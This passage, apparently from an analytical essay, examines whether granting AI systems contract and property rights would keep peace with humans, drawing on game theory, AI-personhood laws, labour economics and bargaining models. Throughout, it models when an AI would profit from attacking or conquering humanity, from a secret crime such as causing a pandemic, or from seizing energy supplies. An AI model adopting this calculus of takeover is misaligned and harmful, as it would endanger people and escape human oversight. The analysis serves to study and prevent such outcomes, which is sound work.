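Peace is now an equilibrium, and each side has its own reasons to maintain it. Humans don't need to be generous to keep respecting the AI's contracts, because they would lose by stopping. This is the main advantage of contracts over negative rights. The total value under peace has also risen from 6,000 in the running matrix to more than 10,000, so neither side gains at the other's expense.

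But peace is not the dominant strategy. Salib and Goldstein write at one point that contract rights can make cooperation dominant, and later concede that their final matrix is an assurance game. The concession is correct, because a player under attack gets 1000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Even if peaceful trade were worth a billion, attack would still be the best reply to attack, because more trade raises R, the payoff from mutual peace, but not P or S, the payoffs a player under attack chooses between.

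At exactly 1,667 rounds, the peaceful equilibrium is also very fragile. Trade beats a lone attack by only 1 unit, so a player does better to attack if they think the other side's chance of attacking is above about one in a thousand. If trade were worth 10,000 to each side, trading would still be the better choice with that chance as high as five in six. The gains from trade therefore have to be well above the break-even point for peace to survive ordinary distrust.

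The figure of 1,667 also depends on the model's assumption that an attacker's 5000 replaces everything it has earned so far. An AI that attacks after 1,000 rounds, having earned 3000, finishes with 5000 rather than 8000. This assumption favours peace, because the more a player has earned, the more it loses by attacking.

Another modeling choice lowers the payoff from peace. In the original game, two parties that left each other alone each got 3000 from pursuing their own aims. Salib and Goldstein drop this option from the combined game because, they say, nobody in a prisoner's dilemma would choose it. But trading partners also leave each other alone, and presumably still pursue their own aims between deals. If they kept the 3000, trade would have to add only a little over 2000, which would take 667 rounds.

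### Impatience and the last round

The model treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that discounting would only mean that peace needs more rounds. This is true only if the players are patient enough. With a discount factor of δ, a gain of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5000 needed to overtake attack only if δ is above 0.9994. An endless series of trades is worth 3000 if δ is 0.999 and 300 if it is 0.99, so no number of rounds would be enough. If δ is 0.9995, trade eventually overtakes attack, but it takes 3,583 rounds instead of the 1,667 needed without discounting.

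The more often the parties trade, the less patient they need to be. If a round lasts a day, a discount factor of 0.9994 means valuing next year's gains about 20 per cent less than today's, and plenty of people and companies are more patient than that. If a round lasts a week, the parties can discount next year's gains by only about 3 per cent. If it lasts a year, they can discount them by only 0.06 per cent, and hardly anyone is that patient. Salib and Goldstein expect contract rights to lead to many billions of agreements, so daily gains might be far larger than 3, though that depends on what humans and AI systems would have to sell each other.

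A low discount factor can come from impatience or from doubt that the trade will continue. Even an AI that cared about the distant future as much as the present would keep the peace only if it put the chance of trade ending in any given round below one in 1,667. If the parties trade weekly, that limit is about 3 per cent a year. An AI that saw a 5 per cent chance each year that a legislature would repeal its rights and leave it with nothing would do better to attack now, so the law has to be stable as well as favourable.

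An inspector who doesn't know an agent's values might not know how patient it is either. An AI whose only goal was to finish some task by Friday would have no use for next year's contracts. Penalties have a similar weakness, since they also come after the attack.

A known end date causes a different problem. Suppose both sides know which round will be the last, and an attacker keeps what it has already earned. In the last round, trading brings 3 more and attacking alone brings 5000 more. Attacking is also better if the other side attacks, so both sides attack. In the round before, neither has any future trade to protect, so both attack then instead. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so the parties fight in the first.

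Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful equilibrium requires a game without a fixed number of rounds, but their appendix contains a peaceful game with exactly three. In that game, a lone attack gives the attacker 10, a mutual attack gives each side 2, and honest trade gives each side 4 per round. Peace holds because, under the accounting rule described above, an attacker doesn't keep its earlier gains. A player who enters the last round with 8 can finish with 12 by trading or 10 by attacking, so it trades. If it could keep its 8, attacking would bring it to 18, so both players would attack in the last round and, anticipating that, in the earlier rounds too.

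Neither rule is right for every agent. A war might well destroy the data centres that an AI had bought with its earnings. But in one of their examples, an AI wants only to discover prime numbers. It would keep its earlier gains, because the primes it found before the war would still count towards its goal.

The parties might also foresee that their trade will end. If they only exchange things that already exist, trade stops once everything belongs to whoever values it most. Salib and Goldstein therefore think private-law rights can protect people in the long run only if human labour keeps some value for AI systems.

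### Which rights to grant and which to withhold

Contract rights are of little use on their own. Without property rights, a government or a private person could seize whatever an AI had earned. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this danger with the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of the merchants it prosecuted. Anyone who had lent money to those merchants lost it, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. Without tort rights, which allow people to sue over harm to themselves or their property, humans could threaten to damage an AI unless it accepted bad terms. An AI would also need fair procedures in court, or its other rights would mean little.

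They are less sure about the right to sue for negligence. If AI systems are extremely good at avoiding accidents, it might be more efficient to leave the precautions to the AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires only that AI systems respond to incentives, so it doesn't depend on the disputed questions of whether they are conscious or can suffer. They nonetheless suggest that people who worry about AI welfare should like private-law rights, since an AI that could earn and spend could get what was good for it even if humans didn't know what that was.

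They would withhold three rights that people value highly. A right to self-improvement could let an AI quickly become much more powerful than humans, and humans who saw this coming might not keep their other promises. A right to reproduce would let AI systems outnumber people by copying themselves. A right to privacy would let an AI develop new abilities in secret, and parties who misjudge each other's strength find it harder to compromise.

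The question of political rights remains open. In many countries, foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship have secure contracts and property even though they can't vote. An AI without a vote might fear that a government would tax away everything it earned, but governments seldom tax these groups that heavily, partly because doing so would destroy the trade that made them worth admitting.

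Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to these rights, much as public companies can sell shares to the public but must publish their accounts. An AI might have to record what it used its computing power for and give regulators copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The law could forbid it to improve itself without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. These rules are meant to stop an AI from using its new wealth to escape the courts.

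### The law as it stands

No legal system yet offers AI systems anything like this. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that AI systems are legal objects, not subjects, everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. Only subjects hold rights and duties. When an object causes harm, courts generally look for a responsible person, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal.

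Some American states have gone further and prohibited AI personhood. Idaho was the first, with a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah followed with Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize legal personhood in artificial intelligence, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things. This presumably applies to courts, in which case Utah's judges could not extend rights to AI systems case by case.

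Tennessee passed its own law in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type. Only two members of the state House voted against it. A press release from the House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentions that companies have already appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives.

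Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed similar bans. A Missouri bill, summarized in the Missouri House's *Legal Personhood*, has nearly the same list as Utah's. An Ohio bill is more specific. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that it would stop AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, and would make human owners or developers responsible for any harm.

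Oklahoma's bill had reached its second chamber by April 2026, according to LegiPlex's *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026). In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He mainly wanted to stop companies from escaping punishment by blaming their AI, for example after a self-driving car crash.

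Maynard's worry is reasonable, because a company might benefit if its victims had to sue an AI with very little money. But a legislature could keep owners liable, as the Ohio bill would, and still let courts enforce an AI's contracts. A ban on AI personhood rules out the liability shield, but it also rules out the trade that enforceable contracts would allow. The "A-corp" that Arbel and colleagues propose might still be allowed in Utah or Tennessee, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. Ohio's ban on AI executives would probably prohibit it.

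Salib and Goldstein doubt that people will recognize AI systems' rights just because trade with them is valuable. A judge is unlikely to ignore a statute because of an argument from game theory, and a company is unlikely to give an outdated system its own bank account unless it has to. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the rights to be in place by the time the first moderate-power AI arrives. The recent statutes support their doubt, but also suggest that legislatures will be hard to persuade.

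### Other legal designs

The simplest alternative is to ban the building of powerful AI systems until people know how to give them safe goals. Salib and Goldstein think this might be wise if it were feasible, but they set it aside because they see political, practical and international obstacles. A ban would make most of their model unnecessary, since the dangerous player would not exist. It would still need to deter human developers effectively, but courts already know how to identify and punish them.

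Alexander and colleagues instead argue that treating advanced AI systems as objects will lead to contradictory rulings, for instance when someone tries to marry a robot or leave it an inheritance. They distinguish "fictional" legal persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, from "non-fictional" ones, such as human beings. The law recognizes non-fictional persons because of what they are, and they automatically get basic rights such as life, due process and freedom of speech.

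The private-law rights discussed here are closer to a company's than to a human's. A legislature could grant some and withhold others, but it could also repeal them, and in the calculation with weekly trade, an AI could tolerate little doubt about repeal. Human-style recognition would probably be harder to reverse and thus more credible. But it would grant many rights together, making it harder to leave out those that might be dangerous.

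*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between humans and AI systems, which both sides would have reason to accept because both would benefit. Sekatskaya argues that threatening to destroy or modify an AI can control it only if the AI values its own continuation and humans permanently know more and hold more physical power. She thinks humans will lose that advantage, and that such threats meanwhile teach AI systems to hide what they want. Like the grand bargain, the contract could not be enforced by a court, so it would have to be self-enforcing, and repeated trade is one way to achieve that, though it might not succeed.

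The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* takes up the private-law proposal and argues that legal rights would make AI systems less deceptive, since they could pursue their goals openly. An AI that wanted paperclips and was about as capable as a person could buy or make them, while theft or violence might get it switched off. The essay recommends combining rights with some controls on AI systems.

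One commenter on the essay objects that rights only move the line between legal and illegal conduct, and that an AI with different goals will look for ways to break the law wherever that line is. For example, an AI that owns property can make more paperclips than one that doesn't, but it might make even more if it could also secretly start a pandemic. The author replies that laws can be written so that the great majority of possible agents would do better by trading with people than by harming them, but concedes that this excludes agents that value theft or harm for its own sake.

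The commenter's example shows a gap in the model of repeated trade, which assumes that an attack always ends the game. A secret crime might leave the courts and most of the criminal's trading partners in place, so the criminal loses its future trade only if it is caught. Suppose that causing a pandemic would double an AI's wealth, but that the AI has a 40 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything. On average it would finish with 1.2 times its starting wealth, so it would go ahead. The chance of detection would have to be above one half to stop it, however profitable its honest business was, because the crime would double the value of that business too.

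## Whether trade is worth more than conquest

Once humans and AI systems have no property left worth exchanging, peace through repeated trade depends on human work. An AI far more capable than people would still have to be willing to pay for that work, and the work would have to be worth more to it than what it could take by force.

### Why a better worker hires a worse one

A producer has an absolute advantage at a task if it can do the task more efficiently than others. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to keep some absolute advantages for a while. Training data for some jobs may be hard to get, hands may remain better than robots at delicate work, and AI systems trained on human writing might prefer that humans do certain things. But Salib and Goldstein think AI will probably become more efficient than humans at every task it values.

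Trade can continue even then because of comparative advantage. The party with the comparative advantage in a task is the one that gives up the least by doing it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in earnings. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Alice is twice as fast.

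The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applies this reasoning to computing power. Suppose an AI can use a certain amount of it to produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor seeing the same patient produces $200 of value. The AI produces five times as much value as the doctor, but using it to see the patient means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient.

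The same reasoning limits what the human can earn. Alice would never pay Betty more than $500, and if Alice could do her taxes in one minute, she would pay at most about $17.

### An AI short of chips and an AI short of energy

Alice has limited time, so she hires Betty. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of the chips and electricity each copy needs than of time. Salib and Goldstein give two conditions for such an AI to keep hiring people. First, the AI must be limited by a resource that human workers use little of. Second, it must lose something valuable whenever it diverts that resource to another task.

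An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible meets the second condition, because there are infinitely many primes and more computing power always helps. An AI that wanted only the first billion primes might eventually have chips to spare, and then it would have no reason to hire anyone. It would also have less reason to conquer anyone, but people who didn't know an AI's goal couldn't tell which kind they were dealing with.

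The first condition depends on what the AI is short of. Suppose someone has to repair a server, and the job uses these resources:

| | Chip-hours | Units of energy |
|---|---|---|
| **AI with a robot** | 2 | 1 |
| **Human** | 0 | 5 |

The human's energy includes food and heating. If chips are scarce, so that a chip-hour is worth 10 to the AI and a unit of energy is worth 1, the repair costs the AI 21 with a robot and 5 with a human. The AI could pay the human anything under 16 on top of the energy and still spend less than it would on the robot. If energy is scarce instead and the values are reversed, the robot costs 12 and the human costs 50. Hiring the human is cheaper only while a chip-hour is worth more than two units of energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

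Smith makes a similar concession with the example of horses. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed urban land and human care, and once there were cars, that land and care could be used more profitably elsewhere. People and AI systems would compete for energy in much the same way. Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit, since the cost of a chip factory doubles roughly every four years while energy prices have changed little. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he recommended laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

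Such laws would help satisfy the first condition. A cap on data centres would keep computing power scarce, which would make human labour more valuable to an AI. But the cap would also give the AI another reason to attack, because an AI that overthrew the government would no longer have to obey it.

Dealing with people also takes computing time. The human in the repair example uses no chip-hours, but the AI may have to explain the job, check the work and sometimes go to court. If this takes 1.5 chip-hours, the most the AI would pay on top of the energy falls from 16 to 1. If it takes 2, the human is never worth hiring, however scarce chips are. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, a reply to Smith, objects more generally that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down in conditions very different from the usual ones. Supervision is an example.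 In trade between two countries, its cost is usually small compared with the value of the goods, but an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person might finish many jobs in less time than it takes to describe them.

### What human work would be worth

Smith argues that human workers would still be needed if AI became cheaper. A richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, so diverting it to lesser tasks would give up more and more value. In the repair example, suppose better software cuts the robot's computing from 2 chip-hours to 0.4. When chips are scarce, its repair now costs 5, the same as the human's energy alone, so the human can earn nothing extra. But if the AI also becomes five times better at finding primes, a chip-hour is worth 50 and the robot's repair costs 21 again. Human pay therefore holds up only if AI improves at its most valuable work about as fast as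 it improves at the work people do.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which AI can do any job given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, the output of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, so it would eventually be profitable to have AI do that work as well. People might keep some supplementary work to themselves. In either kind of work, they couldn't earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

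This doesn't have to mean low pay. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because they could otherwise move to a zone without AI and work as before. If AI also speeds up science, each unit of computing power produces more, and wages rise with it. But labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, 10^21 for all the world's computers today and perhaps 10^54 in the long run. Eight billion brains would come to at most about 10^28, a negligible fraction of 10^54. But by these estimates all human brains together still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of today's computers, so it could take a long time for labour's share to get close to zero.

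Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic about pay. Restrepo's zone without AI would need land and energy, and AI systems would be bidding for both. Barnett treats copies of AI systems as extra workers. In a standard model of production, if only the number of workers L grows, wages change in proportion to L^(a − 1), where a is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.6, ten times as many workers would cut wages to about 40 per cent of their old level.

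Barnett thinks new technology and new factories might make up for this for many years, but he expects innovation to slow eventually while land and energy remain scarce. Since an AI may need less energy than a person to do the same work, wages could then fall below what a person needs to survive. He puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which implies that people will be relatively good at something but doesn't guarantee that they will earn enough to buy food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before cars.

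How soon this might happen depends largely on how fast computing power grows and how much of it each job needs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that tasks people find easy, such as moving around and handling objects, can need enormous amounts of computation. If these tasks need enough computation and computing power stops growing, people could keep doing them indefinitely and keep a positive share of income. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also doubt that computing power will grow as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year around 2000 but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. They cite an analysis which found that, for many jobs computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

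Costs have recently fallen much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If this continued, a task that costs an AI $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Copies are also becoming plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. These figures concern thinking more than physical work, so people could still keep jobs like server repair for longer.

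*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that jobs are safer when their results are hard to measure, and that the skill they require matters less. Where results are easy to measure, pay falls towards the cost of computing. Other work can pay very well, but only until someone finds a way to measure it. That would be a problem for a peace based on trade, because one technical advance could suddenly remove much of what people can sell.

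### Taking instead of trading

Even if an AI would gain by hiring people, it might gain more by attacking them. Comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no trade. An AI that conquers humanity loses the trade but gets everything people own.

Suppose an AI and humans each have resources worth 1000 a year to the AI, and a successful attack would destroy 30 per cent of the total. The attack would leave the AI with 1400 a year, so trade with humans has to be worth more than 400 a year to the AI to prevent it. In general, if the AI's resources are worth a to it, the humans' resources would be worth h to it, and fighting destroys a fraction d of the total, trade has to be worth more than h − d(a + h).

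This is negative if people own a smaller share of the total than fighting would destroy. In the example, if people's resources were worth only 200 a year, an attack would leave the AI with 840, and it would prefer peace even without trade. So an AI may be less dangerous when it is rich compared with people, as long as fighting remains destructive. However, a stronger AI could probably win with less damage, which would also make d smaller.

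Salib and Goldstein suggest increasing d by building a system that automatically destroys resources an AI would want if it took over. The Soviet "Dead Hand" was similar, designed to launch nuclear missiles after the country's leaders had died. If the system doubled the losses to 60 per cent, the attack in the first example would leave the AI with 800. However, the AI would have to believe that it couldn't disable the system first, and people would have to live with the risk of a false alarm.

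In Restrepo's model, the gains from trade between people and an AI could eventually disappear. Long-run output is A(Q + H) if all work is bottleneck work, where Q is the total amount of computing power, H is the amount needed to replicate all human work, and A is what each unit of computing power produces. Workers receive AH, which is exactly what they add. The owners of the computers receive AQ, and would still receive it if every worker disappeared. An AI that owned its own computers would therefore lose nothing by doing without people, and it could take the computers that people own. Before the economy reaches that limit, human work makes scarce computing power more productive, so the AI would lose something by attacking.

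Many replies to the worry about wages do not show that an AI would gain more from trade than from conquest. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, point out that people also earn income from investments, and they expect most people to become much better off even if wages collapse. Restrepo suggests sharing out the income from computing power. Either source of income would give people a reason to keep the peace, which they might not have if trade left them unable to buy food. But an attacker could take the investments. If people live mainly on property, h is large and the AI gets little in return for leaving that property alone.

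The income might not reach most people anyway. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, in which case workers might not even receive the value of what they produce. The legal system would then have difficulty protecting ordinary people's contracts, even if no AI tried to break them.

### Evidence from towns, voters and states

Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence that trade makes violence less likely among people. The most detailed study, Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), compares towns in South Asia. From about the 8th to the 17th century, Muslims had an advantage in trade across the Indian Ocean because the pilgrimage to Mecca created an enormous textile market that non-Muslims could not easily enter. Hindus in the ports therefore gained from having Muslim traders nearby. A Muslim army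 had sacked the Hindu temple at Somnath in 1026, but in 1262 the temple's authorities granted land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he would settle in the neighbouring port.

Jha finds that between 1850 and 1950 the medieval ports were one-fifth as prone to Hindu–Muslim riots as similar towns, although Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the trade long before. From 1950 to 1995 they were still about half as prone. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than the other towns, so one would normally expect them to be more violent.

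To check whether traders had simply chosen towns that were already tolerant, Jha looks at towns that became ports because the medieval coastline gave them a natural harbour, and finds similar reductions in violence. Medieval ports that later silted up also remained more peaceful, while modern ports without a medieval history did not show the effect. This makes it fairly likely that medieval trade itself made these towns more peaceful, through organizations and customs that outlasted it.

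Jha argues that trade keeps the peace only if each group provides something the other can neither seize nor easily copy, and if there is a peaceful way to share the gains. Muslim traders met the first condition through a network of pilgrims, which nobody could steal. They met the second because any Muslim could enter the trade, and the resulting competition kept prices down for their Hindu customers. In inland towns, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons, a history of skilled crafts was associated with more violence later.

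These conditions seem hard for humans and AI systems to meet. Jha lists machines and land among the things an attacker can seize, and craft skills among those a rival can copy. AI developers are trying to copy nearly every human skill, and people might be able to seize an AI's weights and run it on their own terms. The ports are therefore better evidence for peace while each side still has something the other can't reproduce than for peace in the long run.

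*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) reports a randomized experiment on how financial markets affect people's views of a conflict. Before the Israeli election of March 2015, the experiment assigned 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters either to a control group or to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth $50 or $100, which they could trade for up to seven weeks. The treatment reduced votes for parties sceptical of peace negotiations by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36 per cent in the control group, and increased votes for parties that wanted to restart the peace process by 4 to 6 points, from 25 per cent.

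The effect was at least as strong among participants whose assets the experimenters had cashed out before the election, so participants were not just voting to protect their investments. They seem to have learned more about the economic costs of conflict. About 30 per cent of the effect on support for peace initiatives came from greater attention to economic issues and higher estimates of what peace would do for Israel's economy. The change in voting intentions was still there a year later.

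Jha and Shayo measured votes rather than violence, and their result applies more to the human side of the bargain than to the AI. Owning shares in businesses that depend on AI might make voters more willing to respect AI systems' contracts. An AI might learn about the losses from war by owning shares, but only if it had badly underestimated them and cared about what war would destroy.

Studies of wars between states cover many more cases, but researchers can't assign trade at random. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), John Oneal and Bruce Russett examined pairs of states from 1885 to 1992 to see which got into military disputes. They measured each state's dependence on the other by the trade between them as a share of its economy. Disputes were less likely when even the less dependent state relied heavily on the trade, after allowing for factors such as distance, alliances and relative power.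 A 1999 review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict.

States may trade more because they expect to get along, which could explain part of this relationship. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because most military disputes fall far short of total war, and a state that loses usually survives to trade again. An AI considering a permanent takeover would weigh all future trade against everything it could seize, a choice few governments have faced.

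*Make Trade Not War?* (Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, 2008) examined military conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other. But countries that traded more with the rest of the world were more likely to fight a given opponent, because they could replace the lost trade by dealing with others. A country that buys all its grain from its neighbour has a lot to lose by invading, but much less if it can buy the same grain from twenty other countries.

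This effect should apply to agents with almost any goals, since it depends only on how easily they can replace a trading partner. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts with anyone willing, which would make each system less dependent on any particular country or company. An AI that attacked all of humanity would lose every human partner at once but could still trade with other AI systems. If those systems came to supply most of what it needed, it would lose little trade by attacking people.

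## Settling disputes when strength and aims are hidden

An AI that didn't need to trade with humans would still lose something by fighting, because war destroys part of what the winner hopes to take. If both sides know roughly how a war would end, they can agree on a similar division in advance and avoid the damage. A court or mediator might help them do this even if they had nothing to sell each other.

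### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. A war would destroy 20 of it, the winner would take the rest, and each side would win half the time. War is then worth 40 to each side on average, so both do at least as well with any split that gives each of them 40 or more. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), calls the set of splits that both sides prefer to war the bargaining range. In his notation, side A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB, as fractions of what the prize is worth to them. A prefers any share above p − cA to war, and B prefers any split that leaves A with less than p + cB. If war costs both sides something, some splits always fall between these limits.

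The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war depends on their relative strength, not on fairness. If A would win nine times in ten, war is worth 72 to A and 8 to B, so both prefer a peaceful settlement only if it gives A between 72 and 92.

Fearon finds two main explanations for why rational states fight destructive wars when they could have agreed on the result beforehand. A side may be unable to commit itself to an agreement, for instance because it is growing stronger, or the sides may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Many scholars have argued that wars happen because no government stands above states to prevent them. Fearon replies that this explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose to fight rather than settle.

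If each side in the example is sure that it will win, each expects 80 from war, and no split of 100 gives both that much. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same evidence would agree on the odds, so a disagreement like this must come from facts that only one side knows, such as its military plans. Sharing those facts could remove the disagreement, but a side that can get a larger share by seeming strong has reason to exaggerate, and one with a secret weapon may lose its advantage by revealing it. In 1914, Germany's leaders could have asked Britain whether it would fight, but they would have had little reason to believe the answer.

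### A contract that always keeps the peace

Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, ask whether a well-designed settlement can overcome this problem. Each party knows its own strength but not the other's. Both report their strength in private, and a contract specifies, for every pair of reports, how to divide the prize and how likely the settlement is to fail and lead to a fight, such as a war or a trial.

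The contract must meet two conditions. The participation constraint requires that every type of party expect at least as much from the contract as from fighting, since otherwise it will not sign. The truth-telling constraint requires that no type gain by misreporting its strength. A theorem called the revelation principle shows that such a contract can reproduce the outcome of any bargaining procedure, because the parties could report their types and the contract could apply the strategies they would have used. So if no contract of this kind always keeps the peace, no form of negotiation does either.

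Let θ be the fraction of the prize that survives a fight. Let W₁ be the average chance that the strongest type of party 1 would beat the opponents it might face, and let W₂ be the same for party 2. Bester and Wärneryd prove that a contract that always keeps the peace exists if and only if θ ≤ 1/(W₁ + W₂).

If a contract never leads to a fight, a weak party can claim to be strong without any risk, so every type would make whichever report brings the largest share on average. To keep reports honest, the contract must therefore give every type of a party the same average share. That share must be at least what the strongest type expects from fighting, which is θW₁ or θW₂ depending on the party. The two shares can't add up to more than the whole prize, so such a contract can exist only if θ(W₁ + W₂) is at most 1.

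Suppose each party is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong party beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time, and parties of equal strength each win half the time. A strong party then expects to win 70 per cent of its fights, so W₁ + W₂ is 1.4. For a contract to be acceptable to every type, θ can be at most 0.714, which means war has to destroy at least about 29 per cent of the prize. If war destroys only 20 per cent of a prize worth 100, a strong party expects 56 from fighting. The contract would have to give each side 56, which is impossible. Some risk of war therefore remains, although both sides know that there is always a division they would prefer to fighting.

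The risk comes from strong types, but the problem is worse when they are rare, because a strong party is then confident of meeting a weak opponent. If one party in ten is strong, a peaceful contract exists only if war would destroy at least 42 per cent of the prize. If nine in ten are strong, 7 per cent is enough. Bester and Wärneryd see some truth here in the Roman writer Vegetius's advice that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. They also find that, if extra strength brings diminishing returns, better information about the other side's strength makes a peaceful contract easier to reach, which is an argument for inspections.

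If any contract can secure peace, a fixed split can. A court would therefore need to know only how strong parties like these might be, how likely each possibility is, and how much a fight would destroy, not how strong these particular parties are.

### When war destroys more than half

If war destroys more than half of the prize, even a party certain to win ends up with less than half. Every party then prefers an equal split to fighting, whatever its strength and whatever it believes about its opponent. This is the closest that Bester and Wärneryd's model comes to making peace a dominant strategy.

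Suppose the parties fight unless both accept the split. Accepting is then better than refusing if the other party accepts, and makes no difference if the other party refuses, since there will be a war anyway. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant, because it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.

This argument assumes that a party that accepts the split can fight just as well as if it had attacked first. That isn't true in the running matrix, where mutual attack destroys two thirds of the 6000 total, but a lone attack destroys only one sixth and gives the attacker the rest. To rely on the equal split, a legal system would have to make surprise attacks much less useful, perhaps by ensuring that each side had time to respond. It might also make conquest more destructive, as Salib and Goldstein suggest with their system for destroying resources after a takeover,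 but the losses would have to exceed half of the total.

An equal split could also require a large sacrifice from humans while they own nearly everything. As in the comparison of trade with conquest, an AI sure of victory would accept the split only if war would destroy at least as much as the humans' share.

### Which unknown aims matter

Hidden strength is harder to deal with than some kinds of hidden aims. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) compares disputes in which each side's costs of fighting are secret with disputes in which its strength is secret. Their example of hidden aims is the 1930s, when British officials knew a fair amount about Germany's weapons but not how far Hitler would go. Their example of hidden strength is the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, when Egypt and Syria knew that Israel would defend itself but not how well it would cope with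 a surprise attack on two fronts.

If everyone knows the odds, giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning works even when the costs of war are secret. A side that would win 60 per cent of the time gets 60 per cent of the prize. War would bring it 60 per cent minus its costs, so it accepts the share whether those costs are large or small. Costs are measured relative to how much a side values the prize, so the rule also works when nobody knows how badly that side wants to win. An AI desperate for computing power and an AI that would just like some more would both accept the 60 per cent.

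The rule works because a determined party gets nothing extra. Fey and Ramsay show that this is unavoidable when the cost of war to a party could be any amount from zero up. A procedure that always keeps the peace must give a party the same amount on average however determined it is, so a procedure that rewards determination must sometimes lead to war.

If strength is secret and the damage from war is known, every voluntary procedure carries some risk of war unless the damage is high enough. In the two-type example, suppose war does a fixed amount of damage to each side, whether it wins or loses. Two strong sides each expect 70 minus that damage from war, so the damage to both must total at least 40 for a peaceful split to satisfy them. This is more than the 29 in Bester and Wärneryd's version because there the damage reduces only the winner's share.

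An outsider could pay the parties to make up the difference. If war costs each side 10, a subsidy of 20 would be enough, though Fey and Ramsay note in *Mechanism Design Goes to War* (2008) that the subsidy can sometimes be as large as the whole prize. They also find that letting the mediator keep part of the prize, to make claiming to be strong less attractive, never makes a peaceful settlement possible where it was impossible before.

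These results are encouraging for agents with unknown values, but they all assume that the agents value the prize in certain ways, for instance that they don't like gambling. Suppose an agent values a share of the prize at the square of its size. Half of the prize is then worth 0.25 to it, while an even chance of winning 80 per cent is worth 0.32, so it would reject an equal split in the opening example. A war that destroyed more than half of the prize would deter this agent too, since even certain victory would leave it with less than an equal split. But the amount destroyed would have to be predictable. A war that leaves 80 per cent half the time and nothing otherwise destroys 60 per cent on average, yet the same agent would still start it if sure of winning.

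The parties must also be able to divide the prize. Fearon thinks they nearly always can, because they can trade one issue for another or add a payment, as the United States did when it bought Alaska. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the parties can't divide the prize. In the opening example, a fair lottery for the whole prize is worth 50 to each side, compared with 40 from war. But whoever loses the draw has nothing and could still get 40 on average by fighting, so somebody has to enforce the result. Payments might not help if an agent has a single aim that money can't advance.

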